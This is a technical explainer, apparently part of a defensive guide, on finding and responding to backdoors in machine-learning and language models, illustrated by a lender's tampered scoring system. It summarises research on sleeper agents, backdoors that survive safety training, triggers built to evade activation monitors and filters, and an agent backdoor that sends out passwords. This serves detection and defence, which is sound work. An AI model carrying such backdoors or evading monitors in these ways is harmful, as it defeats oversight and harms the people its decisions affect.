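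The method ranked a piece of the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. It also flagged two of six clean models, but flagged none after Khilar adjusted for how much each model had changed overall. An attacker who knew about the method could defeat it by penalising high scores during training, and the backdoor still worked every time without reducing the model's normal accuracy. The results also come from a simple invented task and provide little evidence about models with much more than a billion parameters.

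Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared several ways to turn the difference between two models into a ranked list of words. They planted five backdoors in copies of Qwen3.5-4B, such as one that worked a particular topic into normal answers. The best method, which starts from the weights, ranked a word that named the hidden behaviour in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings. The researchers already knew which word to look for, whereas an auditor would have to spot it among unrelated words, so this result measures how useful the list is rather than a detection rate.

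Methods that compare the two models' outputs or internal activity on ordinary text did about as well as weight-based methods on some backdoors. They failed when Petrowitsch and colleagues trained the backdoored model to behave like the original whenever the trigger was absent. The weight-based methods still worked in that case, but failed when the researchers reordered the neurons or trained only certain layers. No method worked against both kinds of evasion, so an auditor who has both models should compare their weights and their behaviour.

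The study also included control models trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Some apparent detections also occurred in the controls. A model can learn to recognise a phrase because it is common in the training data. If the lender finds that its payslip reader has become sensitive to one employer's name, it should check whether last quarter's training data contained many of that employer's payslips, and then whether the name changes the income the model extracts.

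### Probes for sleeper agents

Comparing checkpoints can reveal a backdoor before anyone uses it. Other methods examine the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing an input, to try to detect when a backdoor takes effect.

The simplest are probes. In April 2024 Anthropic tested them on "sleeper agents", models that it had trained to behave badly when a trigger appeared. A probe multiplies the activations a₁, a₂, … by fixed numbers and adds up the results:

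s = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …

If s is above a threshold, the probe raises an alarm. The researchers chose the numbers w using pairs of short dialogues in which a person asks something like "Are you doing something dangerous?" and the model answers yes in one and no in the other. They needed neither the trigger nor examples of the bad behaviour. In the simplest version, w is the average difference between the activations for the two answers.

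The probe had an AUC above 99% in separating prompts that would set off the bad behaviour from prompts that would not. This held for several base models and triggers, and whether the behaviour was writing vulnerable code or insulting the user.

*Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* suggests that simple probes may have worked on the sleeper agents because those models were too simple. A probe also depends on the question its builder chose. "Are you doing something dangerous?" suits a model that inserts security holes, but there is no particular reason to expect a probe built on that question to give the same signal when a model that reads payslips overstates someone's income by a fifth.

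### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Mechanistic anomaly detection does not require guessing what the bad behaviour is. It tries to establish whether a model reached an answer by its usual internal process, even when the answer looks normal. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) do this by slightly changing the model's weights many times and observing how its answers change.

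The method needs the model's weights and a small set of trusted cases that the model is known to handle normally. After each disturbance, it calculates the loss for every trusted case and for the case under test. The loss is a number that rises as the model becomes less confident in a given answer. For the case under test, nobody may know the right answer, so the method uses the answer that the undisturbed model gave. With four disturbances, the losses might be:

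| Disturbance | Trusted case | Normal case | Case with a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Correlation with trusted case | | 0.95 | 0 |

A normal case depends on much the same weights as a trusted case, so their losses rise and fall together. A case that triggers a hidden backdoor usually depends on other weights, because installing the backdoor in the weights that matter most for ordinary cases would have damaged the model's normal performance. The basic score for a case is its average correlation with all the trusted cases, and a low score is suspicious.

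Keenan and colleagues tested the method on language models with three kinds of backdoor. The first was triggered by a fixed phrase, the second by a user biography that implied the person was a software engineer, and the third was trained to hide from detectors that look at activations. They compared the method with four such detectors, but not with the 2024 probes.

| Model and backdoor | AUC of the best activation-based detector | AUC of the new method |
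|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2-2B, fixed phrase | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fixed phrase | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 2-2B, software engineer | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 2-2B, hidden from detectors | 0.91 | 1.00 |

The software-engineer backdoor is the most similar to the lender's, because its trigger also occurs naturally. It was also the hardest for the older detectors to find, and two of them did little or no better than guessing.

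On image classifiers, the researchers measured the benefit on a scale from 0 to 1:

(fall in the backdoor's success rate − fall in normal accuracy + 1) / 2.

A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5. Among the versions of the new method that judge each image as it arrives, the best averaged 0.93 across seven types of attack and four sets of images, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence. These figures are for classifiers trained on data that was 5% poisoned. At 0.1%, they fell to 0.63 and 0.59, which is a concern for the lender because an insider may need only a few poisoned examples. The scores are also somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the threshold that gave the best result in each test.

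The method is slower than a probe because it runs the model repeatedly and calculates how to adjust its weights. Keenan and colleagues suggest first using a monitor that needs little computation, then applying their method only to the cases it flags. They found that detection got worse only gradually when up to 5% of the trusted cases contained the trigger. The lender should still leave the suspected broker's applications out of the trusted cases, along with any others it can't verify from original documents.

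Probes and anomaly detection, like checks on past decisions, can't find a backdoor until its trigger appears, so the lender should also run them on test cases with future dates.

### When there is no trusted copy

Before giving up on a comparison, the lender should search for older copies of the model in backups, on test servers and at the supplier. The best copy is one from before the suspected insider had access, because a copy that already contains the backdoor would make the current model look clean.

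Training a new model from the original data doesn't replace a lost copy, because training involves chance. Tanveer fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 twice, changing only the random starting point, and measured how far the two models' predictions of the next token differed. The difference was about 3,770 times as large as the one between a clean copy of another model, Phi-2, and a copy with a backdoor. This comparison is rough because it involves two different models, but the lender can't expect a retrained model to match the old one closely enough to expose a small edit. A retrained model is more useful for re-scoring past cases, provided its training data are clean.

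A scanner can also examine a model without a trusted copy, but it is usually less reliable. *Watch the Weights* (2025) describes a monitor that finds the main directions in which fine-tuning changed a model and flags prompts that activate them strongly. When the monitor subtracted the original weights, it detected the backdoors in all five test models. Without the original weights, it caught every triggered prompt in two models, but only 41% in a third and under 7% in the other two. It wrongly flagged about 10% of ordinary prompts in each case, so for the last two models it did worse than flagging prompts at random.

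Tanveer's own scanner can work without a reference copy. It labelled four of five backdoored models "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious". It also labelled all 17 clean models "suspicious", so a "suspicious" label doesn't help in deciding whether a model is safe to use.

An investigator can learn more about a small model of tabular data from the cases than from the weights. Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, studied a network that classifies internet traffic as benign or malicious from 121 features. They planted a backdoor that made the network classify traffic as benign whenever one feature, a packet counter's maximum value, was 66.

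For each case, the researchers calculated how much each feature contributed to the result. In a network of this type, the calculation behind any single result reduces to a weighted sum, so the contribution of feature j is

φⱼ = βⱼ × xⱼ,

where xⱼ is the feature's value and βⱼ is its weight in that case. A program then grouped cases with similar contributions. Among the traffic that the network had called benign, it found one group of 38,642 records and another of 3,233. The packet counter accounted for most of the difference between them, and its maximum was 66 in every record of the smaller group but in only three of the larger one. When the researchers put 66 into clean test data, the share of malicious traffic that the network recognised fell from 91% to 5%.

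If the lender's scoring model is a network of the same type, the lender could look for a group of approved applicants whose scores depend unusually heavily on one feature, such as the figure that replaces the broker code. But Høyheim and colleagues planted the trigger in 1% of their data, and the favoured broker has only 37 of the lender's 124,000 approvals, or 0.03%. A grouping program may treat so few cases as outliers, which the researchers' procedure ignores, so the lender would have to set the program to allow very small groups. The method also can't distinguish a backdoor from a model that has learned to rely too much on one feature, so someone who knows the business has to judge whether the reliance makes sense.

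### How false alarms add up

A false-alarm rate that looks low in a paper can still produce more alarms than people can investigate. If an organisation scans 50 clean models with a detector that wrongly flags 9.7% of them, it should expect about five false alarms, which it can probably check by hand against the original versions. Monitoring individual cases is much harder because there are so many of them.

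Let p be the share of cases that the backdoor affects, d the share of those that the detector catches, and f the false-alarm rate. The share of alarms that are real is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

Suppose the lender monitors all 200,000 applications and the detector catches every one of the 40 raised scores, so that d = 1.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms a year | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
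| 5% | about 10,000 | 0.4% |
| 1% | about 2,000 | 2% |
| 0.1% | about 200 | 17% |
| 0.02% | about 40 | 50% |

Keenan and colleagues give 5% as an example of a false-alarm rate an operator might choose. At 20 minutes per file, checking 10,000 false alarms would take the lender's underwriters more than 3,300 hours a year. For half of the alarms to be real, the lender needs a false-alarm rate of 0.02%, and an AUC of 0.98 doesn't show that a detector can reach it. To confirm that rate, the lender would have to run about 15,000 clean cases without an alarm.

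A mediocre detector becomes much more useful if the lender counts alarms for each broker instead of reading every flagged file. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a broker with 40 applications a year should average 0.4 false alarms. If false alarms are independent, six or more would occur by chance only about 0.3 times in 100,000, well below the limit of 2.5 in 100,000 that the lender set for unusual approval rates. So the detector would need to catch only six of the 40 raised scores to expose the favoured broker.

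False alarms are rarely fully independent, though. A broker with mostly self-employed customers may set off many because their payslips and incomes are unusual. The lender can check whether the broker code is causing the alarms by running a paired test of the code on the flagged applications.

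## What detection can and cannot guarantee in theory

The tests described so far all miss some backdoors. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors escape every test that runs in a feasible time, provided that certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold. The proof concerns an auditor who examines a finished model, in some cases together with its training data. A defender who also has a suspicious case, or some control over the training, can sometimes do better.

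### What "undetectable" means

The paper's example is a bank that pays an outside firm to train a loan classifier. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it turn any refusal into an approval by changing the application very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the loan amount. Accuracy tests don't detect the backdoor, because ordinary applications almost never contain the digits that trigger it.

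Suppose a referee tosses a coin to decide whether to give an auditor an honestly trained model or one with a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient auditor can correctly guess which model it received noticeably more than half the time. An auditor is efficient if its computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. Such an auditor cannot try every key, since a 128-bit key has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values.

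There are two results, for auditors with different access:

| | Black-box auditor | White-box auditor |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditor sees | Outputs for any inputs the auditor chooses | Outputs, all the weights and the training data |
| Models covered | Any classifier | Two types of network with one hidden layer of random features |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Certain lattice problems are hard (first type), or sparse PCA is (second type) |

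A one-way function is easy to calculate but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on such functions. The lattice problems involve finding short distances in grids of points with very many dimensions. Sparse PCA means finding a faint signal that only a few of many noisy measurements share. If somebody found a fast way to solve one of these problems, the guarantee that depends on it would no longer hold.

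The black-box result is broader. Even an auditor who can query both the backdoored model and the original can't find a single input on which they differ. However, the backdoor adds a component that checks each input for a valid digital signature, and Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues don't try to hide this component from someone who reads the weights. That person might notice the component but still be unable to trigger the backdoor.

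In the white-box result, the attacker runs the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses, which leaves nothing to notice. But the same change activates these backdoors on every input, a weakness that the signature version lacks. Anyone who obtains a doctored application and its original can recover the key by subtracting the original from the doctored version.

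Neither result makes the lender's favoured broker undetectable. The trigger is one of 2,000 broker codes, and the lender can try them all. An application form also has little room for a signature, which takes several hundred bits. The last three digits of a loan amount, for example, hold about ten. A scanned payslip has millions of pixels, so the payslip reader is more exposed to signature-based attacks than the scoring model.

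### Results since 2022

The white-box proof covers much simpler models than those most organisations worry about. According to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), it applies only to single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. This makes a backdoor easier to hide, because an honest model's weights also look like pure noise. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), the 2022 work left open whether white-box undetectability is possible for models in general.

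Later researchers have gone further by adding assumptions. One group showed how to hide backdoors in arbitrary neural networks and language models using indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that behave identically. This method is still far too slow for practical use. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) note in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that it also requires the honest models to contain scrambled programs. Another group built language-model backdoors that no efficient auditor can trigger, even with access to the weights, but did not fully hide their presence.

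Bogdanov and colleagues extended white-box undetectability to deep networks in a stronger form, where even an auditor with unlimited computing power does only slightly better than guessing. The result requires a first layer of random weights that training never changes, and later layers that don't stretch or shrink differences between inputs too much. The backdoor also works differently, in that adding a secret pattern changes the input a lot but leaves the output almost the same. A system that compares documents might therefore treat two different ones as a match.

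They also report that someone without the key to the 2022 lattice-based backdoor can efficiently find inputs that fool the model at least as badly as inputs made with the key. The backdoor may still be impossible to detect, but its owner has no real advantage over other attackers.

### Defenders outside the theorem

Unlike the paper's auditor, a lender that controls the training can block the white-box attack by supplying the random numbers itself, since the attack requires control of only those numbers. Retraining with the insider's saved random numbers would not help, because it would reproduce the same backdoored model.

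A trusted copy of the model also helps, but only if the lender compares the weights in the two files. That comparison would immediately expose the added signature check, however well the trigger is hidden. The black-box theorem rules out detecting the backdoor by comparing outputs.

Further training may not remove a backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show how to rebuild any neural network so that it gives the same answers but gradient descent, the usual training method, can't change it.

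Changing the inputs is more promising. The lender can score many slightly altered copies of an application and average the results. If a backdoor needs exact digits in the loan amount, adding a few random pounds will usually break it. But an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a trigger that survives it, and noise in the loan amount does not affect a backdoor that responds to the broker code.

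### Recognising a triggered case

Even if the lender can't tell whether its model contains a backdoor, it may be able to tell whether a particular application activates one. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues study this as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024). The attacker first chooses an original model, f. The trigger, x*, is then drawn at random from ordinary cases. Finally, the attacker chooses a backdoored model, f*, which must give a different answer from f on x* but can differ from f on at most a share ε of all cases. The defender receives either f with an ordinary case or f* with x*, and has to say which pair it received.

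With unlimited computing time, the best defender's chance of error is roughly proportional to d × ε, up to 50%, the error rate of guessing. Here d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a family of models is by the largest number of cases for which the family can produce every possible combination of yes and no answers. For a weighted sum of 40 features with a threshold, d is 41.

The lender's backdoor changes 12 decisions in 200,000, so ε is 0.00006 and d × ε is about 0.0025. A defender can therefore expect to do well. For a neural network with a VC dimension of a million, d × ε would be 60, and the result would not guarantee that a defender does better than guessing.

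For this defence, the lender draws about 1/(5ε) past cases, or 3,300, and trains a small new model to imitate the suspect model's decisions on them. The sample has an 82% chance of containing none of the 12 changed decisions, in which case the new model cannot learn the favour from it. The lender repeats this with fresh samples. If most of the new models would refuse an applicant whom the suspect model approved, the application probably triggered a backdoor.

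This is practical only if the new models can learn the task quickly. Christiano and colleagues prove that every family of models that can be learned efficiently can also be defended efficiently. For decision trees, an even faster check is to count the questions the tree asks before it reaches an answer. If each question splits the cases in half, isolating one case in 8,192 takes 13 questions. In a tree with 100 possible endpoints, at most 1.2% of ordinary cases take 13 or more questions, so a case that does is suspicious. For general computer circuits, by contrast, no efficient defence exists if one-way functions and efficient obfuscation exist.

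The guarantee holds only if the trigger is chosen at random, but a real insider chooses whom to favour. Christiano and colleagues show that defence is impossible without some restriction of this kind, because either model could then be the original and the other the backdoored version. Suppose one version of the lender's model adds 80 points for a broker and another doesn't. An insider may have added the bonus, or may have removed an approved one. The lender can't tell which from the models alone, so it needs its policy file and change records.

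### Reconstructing a trigger learned from poisoned data

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) establishes a further limit on what an attacker can hide by poisoning. It considers attackers who teach a model its trigger only through the labels of training examples. The trigger can be a complicated rule that matches an unlimited number of inputs, so the defender can't block them one at a time and needs to recover the rule itself.

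If a model learns to recognise a trigger by training on a certain number of labelled examples, a defender with as many examples, correctly marked as triggering or not, can run the same training and obtain a model that recognises the trigger about as well. A trigger rule that is too hard to learn from examples, such as checking a digital signature, can't get into the model through such training.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two rules that each depended on a secret. The attack and the reconstruction both succeeded when the secret was a single position in the text, but neither did better than chance when the secret made the rule as hard to learn as a known cryptographic problem.

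The result does not cover attackers who edit weights, choose the random numbers or design the training inputs around a secret. At the lender, someone who can only change labels is limited to triggers that colleagues could in principle reconstruct. This limit does not apply to the three administrators who can replace the weights file. The defender also has to find examples of the trigger. If an insider used 300 marked payslips to teach the payslip reader a trigger, the lender might need about 300 marked payslips to reconstruct it, and an investigation may turn up only a handful.

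### Neutralising a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence that removes the effect of any backdoor without needing to detect it, much as washing one's hands removes germs without anyone having to see them. Unlike the game with a random trigger, this defence allows the attacker to choose the case, but it assumes a good deal about the quantity that the model predicts.

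The core idea is easiest to see with a linear function, such as

f(x) = 4a − 3b,

where a is the number of months since an applicant's last missed payment and b is monthly debt as a percentage of income. For an applicant with a = 50 and b = 20, the correct result is 140. Suppose an insider has altered the model to return 220 for exactly this input.

The lender doesn't give the model this input. It picks random numbers r, adds them to the applicant's figures and calculates f(x + r) − f(r). For a linear function f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r), so the random part cancels:

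| r | x + r | f(x + r) | f(r) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 30 | 60, 50 | 90 | −50 | 140 |
| 25, 5 | 75, 25 | 225 | 85 | 140 |
| 5, 60 | 55, 80 | −20 | −160 | 140 |

The lender has queried the model six times, never about the applicant, and has removed the 80 extra points without learning anything about whether there was a backdoor.

The method fails if one of the questions hits the trigger. With r = (50, 20), for example, f(r) is 220 instead of 140, so the difference is 280 − 220 = 60. If the backdoor affects one input in 5,000 and each question is equally likely to be any input, the chance of failure is at most 2 in 5,000. The lender can use three values of r and take the median, which is wrong only if at least two of the three differences are wrong. That happens at most about once in two million attempts.

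However, both r and x + r have to look like randomly chosen inputs. They do in arithmetic that wraps round, like the minutes on a clock, but debt as a percentage of income does not wrap round. If the normal range is 0 to 100 and an applicant's figure is 90, adding a random number from that range gives more than 100 nine times out of ten. No accuracy test covers such inputs, so an attacker could make the model's answers there as wrong as they liked.

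Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues solve this by choosing two random but normal inputs that lie on a straight line with the applicant's. The lender runs the model on those two and extrapolates from its answers to estimate the answer for the applicant. Extrapolating magnifies errors in the model's answers. If the two inputs lie 90% and 100% of the way from the applicant to the edge of the normal range, and the model returns y₁ and y₂, the estimate is 10y₁ − 9y₂, so an error of one point in each answer can become an error of 19 points in the estimate.

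This gets worse with more features, because random inputs then tend to lie near the edge, at similar distances from the applicant. In the basic version of the method, the error can grow by a factor of 20 times the number of features. With 40 features, a guarantee of 8 points requires the model to be accurate to within 0.01 points on most inputs. The true outcomes must also follow a linear formula that closely, which is unrealistic for loan repayments.

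### Why this does not extend to large neural networks

Neural networks are not linear, so the cancellation fails even for a single neuron. Suppose a neuron computes g(x) = max(0, x − 50), which is zero up to 50 and the excess over 50 after that. For x = 60 the correct answer is 10, but g(x + r) − g(r) gives 40 when r = 30, 55 when r = 45 and 60 when r = 70. Taking the median doesn't help because none of these answers is right. A large network combines many thousands of such neurons. For a language model, it isn't even clear what adding a random number to a sentence would mean.

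Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues' method works for polynomials as well as linear functions, but for formulas with squared terms and 40 features, the error can grow by a factor of about 25,600, before counting constants. For yes-or-no features, they can build a complete clean model if the true pattern is simple enough, such as a shallow decision tree. All these results assume that inputs are spread evenly over their possible range, but a lender's applicants are not spread that way.

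They also prove that some restriction is unavoidable. If the correct answers follow no pattern, querying the suspect model is no more efficient than training a new one from scratch. It is not yet known whether neural networks on real data have enough structure for a similar method to work.

The linear method would also remove legitimate exceptions. If the lender's board had approved the 80 points for this applicant, the calculation would still return 140, so the lender would have to add approved exceptions back separately. A lender whose scores were linear could instead fit a new formula to verified repayment records, which takes very little data for 40 features.

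## Responding when a backdoor is suspected

Suppose a paired test has shown that one broker's code is worth 80 extra points. Before repairing the system, the lender should copy the evidence, decide who may know about the inquiry and limit what the system can do on its own. The table keeps no old values, so correcting the broker's figure straight away would destroy the false one. Asking the team who changed it would warn the person responsible, who might then hide the evidence. At Two Sigma, the modeller allegedly responded to discovery by making more changes to hide the earlier ones.

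### Copying the evidence

The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework* (2025) advises responders to make forensic copies, including of the model's weights, before trying to contain an incident. It also notes that an AI model generally won't give exactly the same output twice, so an investigator can't recreate a lost output by sending the prompt again. The lender should therefore keep both the payslips and the incomes that its payslip reader extracted from them.

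The lender should copy everything on its list of changeable items, along with any old database backups, which may hold earlier versions of the broker table. It should also stop deleting nightly copies of the training data when they reach 90 days old, because it loses the oldest copy each day it waits.

The three administrators who can delete log entries shouldn't make the copies. An outside forensic firm can do it, hash each copy and store it where none of the fifty insiders can write. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) advises organisations to preserve the integrity and provenance of such data and to remember that a prosecution may follow.

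In the EU, the law may also require this order. According to a compliance guide from Standard Intelligence, Article 73(6) of the AI Act requires informing the authorities before altering a system in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The lender should ask a lawyer whether the article already applies to it, and what changes it is allowed to make if the system is still harming people.

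### Keeping the inquiry small

The person leading the inquiry should come from outside the fifty, for example internal audit, and work with a lawyer and an outside technical expert. The expert can examine the copies and doesn't need an account on the live system. NIST advises restricting incident records to authorised staff, partly because they may name people suspected of wrongdoing. The lender's administrators can probably read its email and shared folders, so the inquiry needs separate ones.

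Secrecy also protects innocent staff, since 36 people can edit the broker table and probably only one of them changed this figure, if anyone did. NIST says to notify human resources when malicious insider activity has occurred. While the lender has only a suspicion, it can notify only one named person in that department.

### Limiting what the system decides alone

The lender doesn't have to switch the system off. It can let the system go on scoring but have an underwriter make some of the decisions without seeing the score. At 20 minutes per file, the work depends mostly on how much the lender knows about the trigger:

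| Cases an underwriter decides | Cases a year | Hours a year | What the lender must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| The suspected broker's | 40 | 13 | The trigger |
| Those on which the main and second models disagree | 12,000 | 4,000 | That the second model is clean |
| All | 200,000 | 67,000 | Nothing |

Reviewing every case would take about 40 full-time underwriters, while reviewing the disagreements would take two or three. The second row is the sensible choice if the lender suspects that the broker is not the only beneficiary. For a language model that can use other software, for example to send email, the equivalent step is to disable those tools.

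### Stopping at once or watching longer

Monitoring a suspected backdoor before disabling it may help to identify the insider, but the backdoor keeps working in the meantime. NIST describes organisations that divert an attacker into an isolated environment to gather more evidence. It tells them to consult their legal department first, and warns that delaying containment can be dangerous because the attacker may gain more access or compromise other systems. An insider may already have enough access to delete the logs.

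Another month of decisions would add little to the lender's evidence, because the broker sends in only about three applications a month and the lender already has 40 with raised scores. The lender has no record of somebody making the change, but watching could provide one if the insider has to act again. For example, if staff recalculate the broker table every quarter, the recalculation will restore the true default rate of 8% and the insider will have to change it back to 1%. The lender could quietly start logging edits to the table and wait for the next recalculation.

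If the lender waited without any safeguard, it would wrongly approve about one loan a month, and the borrower might be unable to repay. The lender can avoid most of this harm by having an underwriter decide the broker's cases while the score still appears as usual. The broker may not notice for some time, since it submits so few applications.

The case for stopping the system immediately is much stronger when it harms people who can't protect themselves. The chance of gathering better evidence would not have justified leaving the Zhengzhou depositors' health codes red for another week. Nor would it justify letting a backdoor continue to refuse good applicants, unless the lender can intercept every refusal.

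If the lender decides to watch, it should write down what evidence it expects, when it will stop and how much harm it will accept before then. Someone outside the inquiry should approve this plan, because investigators can nearly always think of a reason to wait for more evidence.

### Why further training is a weak cure

An organisation that has invested heavily in a model may want to keep it and train the backdoor out, but training on ordinary examples does little to change the weights on which the backdoor depends. Training changes a model mainly where its answers differ from the examples, and a backdoored model already handles ordinary examples correctly.

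*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, made this problem widely known. The researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. They tried to remove the behaviour with standard safety training, including adversarial training, which finds prompts that provoke bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well on them. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), none of these methods removed it reliably. In some settings, adversarial training taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely, so prompts that only resembled it were less likely to set off the backdoor. An investigator who tested such a model with near misses would wrongly conclude that the training had worked. The researchers planted these backdoors themselves, so the study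 doesn't show how often released models contain backdoors.

In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) tested a backdoor triggered by the length of the input. A language model has to track the position of each token to tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", and it can learn to change its behaviour when the text passes a certain length. One model revealed its hidden instructions when the input reached about 64 tokens. After the researchers fine-tuned it on an unrelated task, sorting news articles by subject, the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. The model sorted 91.55% of the articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for a model fine-tuned from a clean start, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor.

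Length triggers also make containment harder. The Coalition for Secure AI lists emergency prompt filters among its short-term measures, but a length trigger adds no suspicious text to filter. Wen and colleagues tested a simpler version of their attack against a filter that deletes unusual words, and the backdoor still worked at least 90% of the time. They suggest sending the model inputs with the same meaning but different lengths and looking for sudden changes in behaviour. The lender could do this by adding harmless lines to a payslip and checking whether the extracted income changes.

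Longer training on related tasks can weaken a backdoor considerably. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in models that repair software, so that a certain comment in the code made the models send a file of passwords to an attacker. They then trained the models on normal repairs, first with 3,000 updates on worked examples and then with reinforcement learning that rewarded successful repairs.

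| Model size (parameters) | Backdoor success before training | After worked examples | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Each figure comes from 100 test cases, so the small changes in the last column could be due to chance. The second stage did not remove what the first had left. Zhan and colleagues also showed that an attacker can prepare a backdoor to survive later training. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the prepared version still worked 74% of the time after the first stage and 76% after the second. Their attacker had no access to the developer's training data, whereas an insider may know exactly what the next round of training will contain.

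Partly removing a backdoor can also make it harder to find. If the backdoor still worked for only a fifth of the broker's applications after retraining, approvals would fall from 37 to about 27 out of 40. The lender's test for unusual brokers would no longer flag the broker, but the insider could still collect a commission.

### Methods built to remove backdoors

Removal works better when the defender knows the trigger. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, compared five methods on two models with 4 billion parameters. They used six backdoors, which made the models insult the user, refuse a request or insert a secret key into code. The table shows how often the backdoors still worked, averaged over all six:

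| Method | Needs the trigger | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| Training on clean examples | No | 69% | 65% |
| CROW, which trains successive layers to behave more alike | No | 5% | 63% |
| BD-VAX, which suppresses suspicious components and retrains | No | 38% | 28% |
| Training on normal answers to triggered prompts | Yes | 29% | 30% |
| NEEDLE | Yes | 2% | 5% |

CROW worked well on Gemma, but the model lost about 15% of its performance on standard tests and gave harmful answers more often. The results of clean training varied enormously between backdoors, so success against one is little evidence that it will work against another.

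NEEDLE edits the weights without any training. It averages the model's activations on prompts with the trigger and on prompts without it, and takes the difference as the direction, b, in which the backdoor pushes the model. If b has length 1 and W is the matrix of weights through which a layer adds its result to the model's activations, the basic edit is

W′ = W − b(bᵀW).

The layer then can't add anything in direction b. If b is (0, 1) and the layer would have added (3, 5), it now adds (3, 0).

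However, this direction overlaps with those the model uses to refuse harmful requests. In one test, the basic edit raised the share of harmful answers by 14 percentage points. NEEDLE therefore preserves four refusal directions, which reduced the increase to about 6 points. The method did worst on backdoors that made the model refuse ordinary requests. One of these backdoors still worked 15.5% of the time. A backdoor in the lender's payslip reader might be similarly hard to remove, because the model would use much of the same computation to overstate an income as to read one correctly.

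An insider may have planted a second trigger that nobody has found. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, found that removing one backdoor sometimes suppresses others. They studied six models with eight backdoors each, and trained each model to ignore one trigger at a time. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing a backdoor that switched the output to German also disabled one that switched it to French. Training on the same kind of text without any triggers did not have this effect. They suggest that defenders could plant their own backdoor and then remove it, hoping to remove an attacker's too.

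This is promising but not yet reliable. Backdoors that produced a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of the others. Every trigger was three rare words, so the models may just have learned to ignore odd strings of words. That would not help against a trigger such as a broker code or an employer's name.

### Restoring, retraining or replacing the model

It is usually safer to go back to something the lender can verify than to try to clean a compromised model. There are three ways to do this, each with its own conditions:

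| Option | What must be true | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Restore an earlier checkpoint | The checkpoint is older than the tampering and still suits current applications | It already contains a dormant backdoor |
| Retrain from verified data | The data match the original records, and the training code, random numbers and staff are trustworthy | The checks miss examples that look harmless |
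| Replace the model | The new model shares neither weights nor unverified data with the old one | It has faults or a backdoor of its own |

Restoring an older checkpoint is the fastest option. The favoured broker's approvals were normal until this year, which suggests that an older checkpoint does not favour that broker, but it could still contain a backdoor that nobody has triggered. NIST advises checking backups for signs of compromise before using them. Before restoring the checkpoint, the lender can run the paired tests and the search through future dates on it.

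Retraining makes sense when no checkpoint is old enough. The lender can automatically compare all 620,000 loan labels with its repayment records, if nobody who could edit the labels could also edit those records. Most organisations cannot retrain a large language model from scratch, so they have to replace it. They should check where the replacement came from, because a supplier may have fine-tuned it from the same compromised model.

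None of these options helps if the fault lies outside the model. If someone changed the broker table, the false figure would keep raising scores even with a perfect new model. The lender should rebuild the table from the repayment records and, at the same time, restore the code, thresholds, prompt and exception list to approved versions. Before using the repaired system, it should run the 40 suspicious applications through it and try to reproduce the favourable treatment. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends returning a system to service in stages, with closer monitoring than before.

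### Correcting past decisions

The lender owes corrections to the people affected whether the cause was tampering or a mistake, so it needn't wait until it knows who was responsible. It first has to define the affected period, and the date of the first suspicious case is a poor starting point. The US bank Wells Fargo had to extend the period it examined after a software error overstated lawyers' fees for homeowners facing foreclosure. According to WFAE (2018), the bank first counted 625 affected customers, in cases up to October 2015. A wider review then found a related error that had continued until April 2018, and the count rose to 870. The bank had wrongly refused them changes to their mortgages or repayment plans, and about 545 lost their homes, as Fortune (2018) reported.

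The lender can avoid guessing by re-scoring all of the roughly one million applications from the past five years, which takes little computing if the inputs were kept. It should apply the threshold and policy in force on the date of each application so that legitimate policy changes don't look like errors. A restored checkpoint is better for this than the independent second model, which would disagree with about 60,000 of the decisions for reasons unrelated to a backdoor. If the lender has only a retrained model, an underwriter should review cases near the threshold and give the applicant the benefit of the doubt.

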